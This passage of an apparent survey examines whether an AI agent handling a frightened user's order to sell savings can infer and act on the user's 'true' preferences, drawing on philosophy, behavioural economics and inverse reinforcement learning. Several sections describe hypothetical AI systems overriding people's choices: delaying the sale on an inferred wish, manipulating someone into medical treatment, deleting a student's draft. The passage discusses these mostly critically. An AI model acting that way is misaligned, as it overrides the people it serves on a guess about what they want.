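- Average length of a visit: 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- Average benefit to the user: (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

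If the benefit would be negative, system 2 keeps the user away. In an invented example, *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

| Content | *p* | *q* | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on impulse | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| Some pull | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 9 |
| Strong pull | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| The most the user will put up with | 0.91 | 0.90 | 20 | 0 |
| No pull on impulse, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

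If a company can change only *p*, it gets the longest visits by raising *p* until the user gains nothing. If it raises *p* any further, the user suddenly quits. The last two rows have visits of the same length, so a company that sees only the length can't tell whether the user gained 20 or nothing. A browser plug-in working for the user would have the same problem if it learned only from what they clicked. The section "Inferring preferences from biased behaviour" discusses this problem.

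In the model, content that appeals to impulse can also be more valuable to system 2, so it isn't always bad. But the model can't be used to answer Rizzo and Whitman's objection, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume from the start that system 2's preferences are the real ones.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for a gap between engagement and stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then read the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

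Twitter's own tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend longer on the site. Users in the audit rated the tweets it chose slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones lower, by 0.18. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. So engagement conflicted only slightly with what people said they wanted, and the conflict appeared in political tweets rather than across the whole feed.

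Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's tweets by the user's own answers. The resulting top ten were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Milli and colleagues think that favouring one's own side in politics may be partly deliberate. If so, an agent that treated every hostile preference as an impulse would correct some users' considered views.

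This is weaker evidence of a considered wish than the phone limits are. Users gave up nothing by rating a tweet, whereas the people who set limits had to live with them. The audit also captured a single moment and re-ranked only about 20 tweets per user, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already selected.

### Holding back an impulse at the person's request

Holding back an impulse can be a way to carry out a person's stated wish. The phone limits stopped people from using an app just when they wanted to go on, but this wasn't an override, because they had chosen those limits earlier. It would have been an override if the phone maker had imposed the same block because it thought people scrolled too much.

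The limits were more practical than "Don't let me sell in a panic" because the app only had to count minutes, not judge anyone's state of mind, and users had a way out. For the savings account, an instruction with similarly checkable conditions might be: "If the fund has fallen by more than 10% in a week and I ask to sell more than half of it, wait until noon the next day, then ask me again and do what I say."

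The rule would also delay the user with a house deposit to pay, who could end up short of money if the fund fell again overnight. They could add an exception for bills due within a week, but a frightened user could then claim to have such a bill. The section "When a mistaken choice may be interfered with" takes up the moral question of whether an earlier instruction should bind someone who now objects to it.

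In the first version of the case, the user has given no earlier instruction, so an agent that delays the sale because the user "would have wanted it to" is acting on an inferred wish.

### Inferring a motive the user has not stated

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes inferences of this kind. A program called Dawn takes screenshots of a person's computer use over several days, and a language model turns them into short factual observations. A second model groups observations that repeat or conflict, even across different activities, and proposes a motive that would explain them. It then does the same with each day's conclusions to find motives that last. Dawn uses the results to suggest what an AI agent could do for the person.

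One participant was writing a report on AI and social media. Dawn had inferred that she switched between sites to cope with difficult work, especially when the work felt uncertain. Dawn proposed splitting the report into small tasks with scheduled breaks, while a comparison agent that knew only about the task proposed an outline. Both offered to help with the report, but Dawn's plan would also have curbed a habit she hadn't asked it to change.

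Zhao and colleagues asked nine people to rate Dawn's inferences, and statements from an existing system that mostly recorded facts, on a scale from −3 to 3. Dawn's inferences scored 1.17 for revealing something important about who the participants were, while the other system's statements scored −0.37. For accuracy, Dawn's inferences scored 1.30 and the other system's statements 1.72, a difference that could be due to chance.

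Another 12 people rated the two agents' proposed actions from 1 to 7. Dawn's scored higher for addressing underlying needs (4.60 against the comparison agent's 3.84), and both scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. These results are encouraging, but the groups were very small, and the ratings measure what people thought of the suggestions, not whether following them helped. People may also rate a description as deep because it sounds perceptive.

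One of the errors illustrates Rizzo and Whitman's objection. Dawn detected that a participant's cooking with friends competed with his research, and inferred that this was bad for him. He wondered, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" On reflection he agreed that the two competed for his time, but not that this was a problem. Another participant found that several inferences didn't sound like her, because Dawn had observed her only during spring break.

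Zhao and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism. They warn that AI output often sounds authoritative, which hides the subjective judgements in it, and they suggest letting users edit the proposed actions or supply the first idea themselves. They also suggest that a feed could show fewer boasts about achievements to someone prone to comparing themselves with others. Doing this without the person's agreement would mean correcting their preferences based on a guess.

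A similar agent might see the user check their savings 20 times on a bad day and read market forums until midnight, and infer that they are selling out of fear. It could raise this on a calm day and offer them the noon rule. If they accept, it has an instruction to follow the next time the market falls. But they might say they have been checking because they need the money for a house, which the screenshots didn't show.

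## Saying what the person would want without the bias

Philosophers and economists have tried to define informed preference, the fourth item on Gabriel's list. They usually start with the actual person, imagine a change such as adding a missing fact or removing a fear, and ask what the changed person would choose.

To compare their answers, suppose the agent knows more than usual about the user who wants to sell. The user has a secure job, needs the £16,000 only for a pension in 25 years, has understood the news correctly, and is frightened.

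### Preferences that survive better thinking

The economist John Harsanyi gave an influential definition of true preferences in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). A person's manifest preferences are the ones their behaviour shows, and may come from false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice".

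Harsanyi held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for them, and he wanted to call some wants irrational without appealing to any other standard. On his view, something a person wants can be bad for them only if it conflicts with what they prefer at some deeper level.

On Harsanyi's account, if the frightened user would hold when calm, their true preference is to hold. But he doesn't say how much fear to remove, and a person with no fear at all might take risks that the user would refuse in every mood they have ever been in.

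Harsanyi also does not treat an unusual attitude to risk as an error. He describes a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, a poor bet if only the money counts. Harsanyi infers that winning matters to this man at least a thousand times as much as losing $5, perhaps because he needs a deposit for a car. By the same reasoning, a user who gives up some expected pension to avoid a small chance of a very poor old age may simply care a great deal about not being poor.

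In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moment. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it survives this and irrational if it fades. Repetition matters because people can know a fact without it affecting what they want. The user may know that markets have recovered from earlier falls and still want to sell, so the test is whether the urge weakens when they recall those recoveries each time it returns.

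The result may depend on how the user pictures the facts. A chart of 25 years of growth might remove the wish to sell, while a neighbour's story of losing half their savings just before retirement might remove the wish to hold. Both could be accurate and relevant. Brandt would have the user consider both, but the user would still have to picture each one in some particular way.

Adrian Piper makes a different objection in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. She argues that because Brandt's procedure works by conditioning rather than reasoning, it tests whether desires are psychologically healthy, not whether they are rational. Brandt had tried to keep his test realistic by counting a desire as irrational only if repeated exposure "would actually diminish it". Piper replies that "would actually" still describes something that hasn't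 happened. A trading agent has the same difficulty at 11 pm, when there is no time to run the procedure.

### An adviser with all the facts

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton asked the slightly different question of what a person's idealised self, fully informed and rational, would want their actual self to want. In his best-known example, retold in *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016), a dehydrated traveller called Lonnie wants milk, but milk would make him feel worse and water would make him feel better. Lonnie's idealised self would want him to want water. Zhuang (2025) summarises Railton's view in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* as the claim that something is good for a person if their idealised self would want their actual self to desire it.

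The informed self is therefore an adviser, choosing for someone who still has all their usual weaknesses, and this can change the answer. Suppose the user would hold if they were calm, but will actually sell everything if the fund falls by another 20%. If they keep the whole £16,000 invested and the fund falls that far, they will sell at £12,800. Suppose also that if they sell half tonight, they will have less at stake and keep the rest invested through the same fall, which would leave them with £14,400. A calm user would hold everything if choosing for themselves, but might advise their frightened self to sell half, accepting that they would then gain only half as much from a recovery.

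Lonnie's case is easy because he wants to feel better throughout and lacks only a fact about milk. Choices between whole ways of life are harder. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the philosopher David Sobel asks how an adviser could know what each life would be like. Descriptions may not be enough, since a person with one set of tastes may not grasp from them how a life feels to someone with another. Living each life in turn doesn't work either. The adviser can't experience the life of an Amish person who has never known anything else while remembering several other lives. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, they still have to recall them all at the end to compare them, and by then they no longer experience any of them from the inside.

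Connie Rosati adds, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), that taking in so much information would change the adviser's character. The actual person may then have no more reason to accept the adviser's wishes than a stranger's. In Sobel's extreme example, the adviser might see the ordinary person's life as most people see life with severe brain damage, and think that person would be better off dead.

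One reply is that the adviser isn't really a second person. According to Metapsychology's review *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton holds that facts about the actual person's dispositions determine what the adviser would want. This is convincing for Lonnie, whose body already responds badly to milk. It is less convincing if the adviser has acquired new tastes. A user who might come to love risk after living thirty other lives has that disposition now, but it gives them little reason to take risks tonight. Zhuang raises a similar objection about things that are good for a person in themselves, rather than as a means to something else. He argues that Railton either struggles to explain why the adviser's wishes about these things should matter to the person or has to reason in a circle.

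A trading agent can avoid many of these objections because it doesn't have to compare whole lives. If the user has misread a headline, it only needs to know what they would do after reading it properly. The objections matter more when the user is choosing between a larger pension and fewer sleepless nights, because an adviser would have to know what both are like for that user.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

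Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a version for machines in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition" is for box B, since that is what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. Harsanyi would call these his manifest and true preferences. Yudkowsky then adds ways of judging how far to trust such an inference:

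- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the inferred wish to the actual person. It is short if Fred would readily agree, medium if he would need long education and argument, and long if he would find the wish incomprehensible.
- Spread is how unpredictable the inferred wish is.
- Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't.

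Yudkowsky also suggests how to choose which emotions to remove, which Harsanyi left open. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but sincerely believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition because Fred rejects the motive. By that standard, an agent should discount the user's fear only if it has some sign that the user rejects fear as a reason to sell. The note "Don't let me sell in a panic" is such a sign, but the first version of the case doesn't include it.

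Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, people should attribute to a friend only wishes the friend would readily agree with, because people are bad at inferring wishes and too inclined to interfere. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it." He makes an exception for something like a genie, which could grant a catastrophic wish. He thinks warning Fred and then granting such a wish anyway would be little different from murder. A trading agent managing one person's savings seems much closer to the friend than to the genie.

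In his full proposal, a superintelligence would act on what humanity as a whole would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together, as far as those wishes agreed. It would need stronger agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent something. If the inferred wishes were too chaotic, an early system would stop or call a programmer.

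Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that would protect people from disasters nearly everyone would object to but let them choose their own pizza toppings. One person's decision to sell an index fund is more like choosing toppings, so the AI would probably leave it to that person.

Yudkowsky doesn't specify how the AI would infer these wishes. He calls the procedure "something complicated" and jokes that the same name could apply to replacing Fred with a potted plant and interpreting its leaves. Arbital describes the scheme as too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, and human values may not converge.

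### Whether there is a true preference to find

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that there may be no definite preference left once a person's errors are removed, contrary to what everyone discussed so far has assumed. They criticise behavioural economists such as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who want to nudge people towards choices that would make them better off by their own judgement. Because people's choices change with how the options are presented, these economists identify that judgement with what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

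In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. As with the disease problem, the inconsistency doesn't show which answer is mistaken.

To show that better reasoning might not help, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, memory, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health, but he may still find that neither consideration outweighs the other. He feels the same pull as Joe towards the more prominent food and breaks no rule of sound reasoning by following it, so his choices can depend on the display too. If someone insisted that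 he rank cake and fruit, he might have to make up a ranking, which would not be a preference that Joe had all along.

For this reason, they say, behavioural economists treat people as if each had an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They accept that some mistakes are clear. If two suppliers sell identical electricity, we can reasonably assume that customers want to pay less. But when someone weighs a larger pension against peace of mind, neither choice is clearly a mistake, much as with choosing between cake and fruit.

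Some economists have tried to calculate the preference they think lies beneath a person's biased choices. Infante and colleagues describe a method by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, then replaces the patient's loss aversion and distorted probabilities with the values that expected utility theory implies.

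An agent could do something similar with a user's past trades. Suppose holding gives an even chance of gaining £3,000 or losing £2,000 by next week, and the trades suggest that the user gives losses twice the weight of gains:

- With the user's own weight, holding scores ½ × 3,000 − ½ × 2 × 2,000 = −500, so they sell.
- With equal weights, it scores ½ × 3,000 − ½ × 2,000 = +500, so the agent holds.

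The agent gets a definite answer only because it has already decided that loss aversion is an error, which is the question it was supposed to settle.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman also calls this method question-begging, but he defends correcting preferences in some cases. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, Hausman thinks that shows he prefers fruit, whether or not he contains an inner rational agent. Infante and colleagues reply in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that Joe's regret depends on where he is. He regrets eating the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might have regretted not bringing enough money to buy it. Asking Joe which of these moods reflects his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on his mood.

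In *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (2023), Beck offers another defence, which distinguishes procedural from structural rationality. Broadly, procedural rationality concerns how someone reasons, while structural rationality concerns whether their attitudes fit together. He argues that we can make sense of correcting preferences in terms of structural rationality, without assuming a perfect reasoner inside the person. But there can be more than one way to make attitudes fit together. The person in Rizzo and Whitman's example could become consistent by discounting at either 10% or 20%.

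Infante and colleagues have a strong case against assuming that people always have a true preference, but they don't show that people never do. Joe's regret is weak evidence because it changes with his surroundings. If a user regretted every panic sale they had made, whether asked at night or over breakfast, and whether prices had since risen or fallen, it would be reasonable to conclude that they prefer not to make such sales.

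Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, raises a problem that would remain even then. She describes someone who refuses a medical treatment out of fear, although they know it would be good for them. An AI built to satisfy preferences might conclude that this person "really wants" the treatment and manipulate them into having it. Following Kant, Wright replies that the person has chosen to refuse, perhaps irrationally, and that the AI should respect this choice before helping with the fear. On this view, the AI should also respect the user's decision to sell, even if their informed preference is to hold.

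### Ranking only what the choices agree on

An AI can sometimes help without knowing a person's full ranking of the options. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could offer all three at once, or explain the inconsistency and ask what the person wants done about it. If the answer depended on how the AI explained the inconsistency, it could go back to offering all three. In either case, it could make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

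The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel turned a similar idea into a formal criterion, which Infante and colleagues summarise. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to the person's welfare. In the cafeteria, the options are foods and the display is an ancillary condition. If someone prefers one option to another under all such conditions, the planner counts the first as better for them. If the preference changes with the conditions, the planner doesn't rank the two.

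This could leave many options unranked, so Bernheim and Rangel suggest ignoring "suspect" choices. A choice is suspect if the conditions in which the person made it impaired their ability to attend to information, process it or do what they intended. Suppose the user would hold on a quiet Sunday, hold at noon after a fall, and sell at 11 pm after a fall. If all three choices count, neither holding nor selling is better, but if the 11 pm choice is suspect, holding is better.

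The agent needs independent evidence to call that choice suspect. It can't use the user's different choice at noon, because it is trying to resolve the conflict between the two. Fear isn't enough by itself either, since some people watch their money more closely when they are worried. Better evidence would be that the user misread the balance on the screen twice, or couldn't say what they were selling.

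When the options can't be ranked, Bernheim and Rangel would have the planner "live with whatever ambiguity remains". An agent that has until morning to sell the fund can't do that for long, because failing to decide means keeping the fund.

In later work, Bernheim makes a distinction similar to the one between correcting means and correcting ends. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, repeats Bernheim's example of Norma, who prefers apples to pears but picks a box that turns out to contain a pear. She was mistaken about the box but not about which fruit she prefers. Bernheim calls the choice of box an indirect judgement and would defer only to direct judgements, which concern things people value for their own sake. Sunstein objects that few judgements are direct, since hardly anyone values apples for their own sake either. This is even clearer with money. Nearly everything about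 the sell order is an indirect judgement, so the distinction protects very little of it from correction.

Sunstein favours a presumption that regulators should respect choices that affect only the chooser, provided the chooser is well informed and sufficiently free of bias. He would let regulators override even a direct judgement if following it would make the person's life go much worse, though he urges great caution.

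### Following the norms of a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against treating anyone's preferences as the target of alignment. They criticise the "preferentist" approach, which counts an AI as aligned with a person if it satisfies that person's preferences as fully as possible. They think people form preferences from their reasons and values as they go, and that those values may have no common scale. If so, a user may have no settled view of how much pension an hour of sleep is worth. Preferences also change over time and conflict across contexts, which makes it unclear what satisfying them would mean.

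Their alternative is to align an AI with the standards that suit its social role. A system with a narrow job would meet the standards for that job, while a general assistant would meet the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these standards. For a trading agent, customers, brokers and regulators might agree that it should confirm any unusually large sale, state the amount in plain figures and then place the order promptly. The user could read this rule before opening the account, and the agent could follow it without guessing what the user would want if calm.

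The people who write the rule still have to choose between this one and others, such as a rule that holds large sales overnight. A natural way to choose is to ask which rule customers would want if they thought about it calmly and knew how often people regret selling. This is again an informed preference, but it concerns a general policy, and customers can state it themselves when their savings are not falling. If they disagree with each other, as they may, a single rule will suit some of them badly.

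### The frightened user's order

For the user at the start of this section, who knows the facts and is frightened, the accounts lead to different actions.

| Account | What the agent has to know | What it does tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | What the user would choose if calm | Holds everything, if a calm user would |
| Brandt | Whether the wish to sell would fade after repeated, vivid reminders | Holds if it would fade, and sells if it would survive |
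| Railton | What the informed user would want for someone who will panic again | Sells half, if a further fall would make the user sell everything |
| Yudkowsky, on helping a friend | Whether the user still disagrees after hearing the argument | Explains the case for holding, and sells if the user isn't persuaded |
| Bernheim and Rangel | Whether the 11 pm choice is suspect | Holds if it is, and otherwise has no ranking to act on |
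| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | What rule people have agreed for trading agents | Confirms the sale and places it, if that is the rule |

If the user had wanted to sell only because they misread a headline, the differences would mostly disappear once the agent pointed out the error. An informed preference is most definite when it depends on a fact the agent can supply and the user can check, and least definite when the user has the facts and is torn between things they value.

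For the first three accounts, the agent also has to predict what the user would choose if they were calmer or better informed than they have ever been. Its evidence is what the user has said and done. If they have sold every time prices fell, that could reflect either a bad habit or a steady dislike of risk.

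## Inferring preferences from biased behaviour

An agent that sees only a user's trades has to work out whether the user sells from habit or because they dislike risk. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of such problems. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a numerical value to each outcome, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's actions and looks for the reward function that would explain them.

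An agent that corrects people needs the right reward function, unlike a system built to imitate someone, which can work with the wrong one (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

### The noisy-rational model

To get from actions to rewards, the system needs a model of how people choose. If it assumed that people always take the best action, a single slip would mislead it. Researchers therefore usually assume that people are noisily rational, which means that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

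P(action) ∝ e^(*β* × value of the action)

The number *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When *β* is zero, they choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose *β* is 1 and the user values one option, holding or selling, 1 unit more than the other. The formula gives them a 73% chance of picking the option they prefer. A system that starts with even odds on which they prefer will put the probability that they prefer selling at 73% after one sale, 95% after three and over 99% after five.

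Inferring preferences from behaviour is reasonable if the user's mistakes are random, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. Panic selling is a systematic mistake. If a user wants to hold their investments but panics and sells whenever the market falls, the system becomes more certain of the wrong answer with every sale. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

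### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues built some common errors into their model of choice so that a program could infer a person's errors and preferences together. Their simulated people walk around a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. They value a reward *d* steps away at 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, so their preferences can reverse as they get closer to it, as in present bias. "Naive" walkers don't foresee these reversals, while "sophisticated" ones do.

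Alice, a naive walker, sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to a closer branch. Suppose *k* is 1, a doughnut is worth 10, and at the start the closer branch is 4 steps away and the café is 7. The doughnut's value is then discounted to 2, and Alice heads for the café only if it is worth more than 16. Later she is 1 step from the second branch and 3 from the café. The doughnut's value is now discounted to 5, and she goes in only if the café is worth less than 20. Her walk therefore puts the café's value between 16 and 20, whereas the noisy-rational model can explain it only as a mistake.

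Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the temptation.

The program calculates how probable each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise is, given the walk. Often several remain plausible. Beth might have taken the long route because she was heading for the noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. In another test, a walker ate doughnuts twice and took Beth's long route to the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that this walker preferred the café. A version that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts.

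Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same walks:

- A group of 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had chosen the café before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.
- Another 71 people, who had no such background, explained one of the walks in their own words. Their three most common kinds of explanation matched the program's top three, and they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary tastes more often than temptation.
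- A further 50 people saw the walker who ate doughnuts twice. In this group, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points.

The last result only weakly supports the program, because it is compatible with an even split. It also compares the share of people who held a view with the program's confidence in that view, which are different quantities. More importantly, all three experiments compare the program only with onlookers, because the walkers were drawings on a map and had no real preferences to check against. Even so, this is the only work in this section that tested a method's inferences against people's. The rest is mathematics and simulations.

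### Many explanations of the same sale

The program could interpret Alice's walk only because Evans and colleagues had told it which errors to consider. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what behaviour reveals without such help. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. If *π* is what the person does in every possible situation, then

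*p*(*R*) = *π*

Armstrong and Mindermann make the problem as easy as they can by assuming that the observer already knows the person's policy, *π*, and can predict everything the person will do. The observer only has to separate *π* into a planner and a reward function. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because for every reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces *π*.

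Suppose the user sells whenever the fund falls by 10% or more. The first three rows of the table apply pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct to this case, and the last row gives the explanation a friend might offer.

| The user as | Planner | Reward function | What would serve the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rational seller | Picks the action with the highest reward | Selling after a fall is worth 1, holding 0 | Selling |
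| An anti-rational seller | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Selling after a fall is worth −1, holding 0 | Holding |
| A seller by rule | Sells after a fall, whatever the rewards | Everything is worth 0 | Either |
| A panicking saver | Plans well, but gives too much weight to relief tonight | A larger pension is worth more than a calm evening | Holding |

All four users make exactly the same trades for the rest of their lives, so watching them for longer doesn't help. This differs from the familiar problem of two reward functions leading to the same best action in one setting. Observers can often solve that problem by watching a rational person in other settings.

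An agent that acts without knowing the reward function can do a great deal of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the agent could follow, there is some reward function under which that policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. If the agent can only sell or hold, tossing a coin limits its expected loss to half the maximum, whereas always doing what the user's behaviour suggests risks the whole loss.

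### Why simpler explanations don't help

The anti-rational seller sounds absurd, and scientists usually deal with absurd theories that fit the data by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. They then show that the odd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

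1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit the behaviour can reproduce the behaviour by running one on the other. No such pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. A programmer can build the odd pairs from that description with a few extra lines. For the rational seller, the extra lines give a reward of 1 to whatever the user does and 0 to everything else.
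3. The odd pairs are therefore within a few lines of the shortest possible.

If a planner and reward function fit a person's behaviour, so does the pair with both signs flipped, in which the person wants the opposite and plans to avoid getting it. The programs for the two pairs are nearly the same length, so favouring simpler programs can't distinguish what the person wants from its exact opposite.

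Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for "reasonable" programming languages, meaning ones that can express the small extra steps briefly. They need this condition because someone could design a language in which the true explanation was a single character. Measuring running time as well as length doesn't remove the difficulty. Simplifying only the reward function or only the planner doesn't either, because the seller by rule has the simplest possible reward function and the rational seller has a very simple planner.

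"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" also argues, without proving it, that the true explanation of a person's behaviour is longer than the odd ones. The true explanation would have to record how strong each bias is in each situation, including details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument. The claim is plausible, but the case against relying on simplicity doesn't need it, because reversing both the person's preferences and how they act on them already gives an equally simple explanation of the same behaviour.

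### Assumptions about people

People guess each other's preferences every day and often agree, so there must be some way around the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which nobody could learn from observation alone. For the savings case, useful assumptions might include:

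- People usually choose reasonably well. This rules out the anti-rational seller.
- A person makes similar decisions in a similar way, so evidence about one fall says something about the next.
- If a person regrets a choice in many different moods, it was probably a mistake.
- People usually mean what they write.

The last assumption, about how people use words, is easy to overlook, but the agent can't learn anything from the note without it. Writing "Don't let me sell in a panic" is also behaviour, and an anti-rational user would write it if they wanted to be left to panic.

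A person's internal reasoning might provide other evidence of their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who matches her opponent's bet. She may want to win his money and be judging her chances by the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident manner that he has an even better hand. Someone who could read her reasoning as a computer program might see which calculation led to the bet. They would still need to know what each part of the program represents, and nobody has worked this out for the parts of a brain.

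### Learning a person's biases from data

Assuming the wrong bias can be as misleading as assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work. A system that looked for present bias instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

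Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this requires assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They then tried adding one of two further assumptions: that the observer knows the person's goals in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal. For the second, they trained a neural network to plan optimally and then adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

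The tests used 12 kinds of simulated people moving around grids, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. Each method's score measures how much reward a perfect planner would collect for the person by pursuing the goals the method inferred.

| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67% |
| Assume the person is noisily rational | 80% |
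| Learn the planner, knowing the goals in some tasks | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86% |
| Learn the planner with no such starting point | 3% |

The last method almost completely failed to infer what people wanted, but it predicted their actions better than the version with the optimal starting point. When the simulated person was optimal, the method predicted 72% of actions on new grids, compared with 64% for that version. A trading agent could likewise become very good at predicting a user's next sale while learning almost nothing about whether the user wants to make it.

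Learning the planner also introduced errors, because neural networks plan imprecisely. For the optimal person, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward, while the learned ones recovered about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than this loss, though better networks could change that.

A broker could apply the approach to the savings case by giving users a practice account with a stated goal, such as ending the year with as much money as possible, and studying their errors. But people are unlikely to panic over pretend money, so the account may not show how fear biases their decisions. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

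### When a bias reveals a preference

A bias can make someone's preferences easier to infer if the observer knows what it is. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated driver who has to merge between two cars. A far-sighted driver, who plans well ahead, merges the same way whether she cares a lot or a little about speed. A short-sighted driver, who plans only a little way ahead, leaves the road to try to overtake if she wants to go fast, but merges normally if she doesn't mind going slowly. Her behaviour provides about half the information needed to tell which of four reward functions she has, while the far-sighted driver's provides almost none.

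Noise can also be informative, because how often someone chooses an option shows how strongly they prefer it. Someone who is perfectly rational and prefers holding will hold every time, however weak the preference. With *β* at 1, a noisily rational person who values holding by 0.4 units more will hold about 60% of the time, and one who values it by 2 units more will hold about 88% of the time. Chan and colleagues prove that in some settings an observer can infer the whole reward function from noisily rational behaviour but nothing about it from perfectly rational behaviour.

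Their simulations covered eight kinds of irrationality in randomly generated environments. With enough data and at the right strength, every kind except loss aversion, modelled on prospect theory, allowed preferences to be inferred more accurately than perfect rationality did. Loss aversion is a leading possible explanation for the sell order, so this encouraging result may not apply there.

The benefit also depends on how the program models the person. When it treated a biased person as noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. But an approximate model was often good enough. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This tolerance for error matters because, as Skalse and Abate argue, no realistic model of human choice will be completely accurate.

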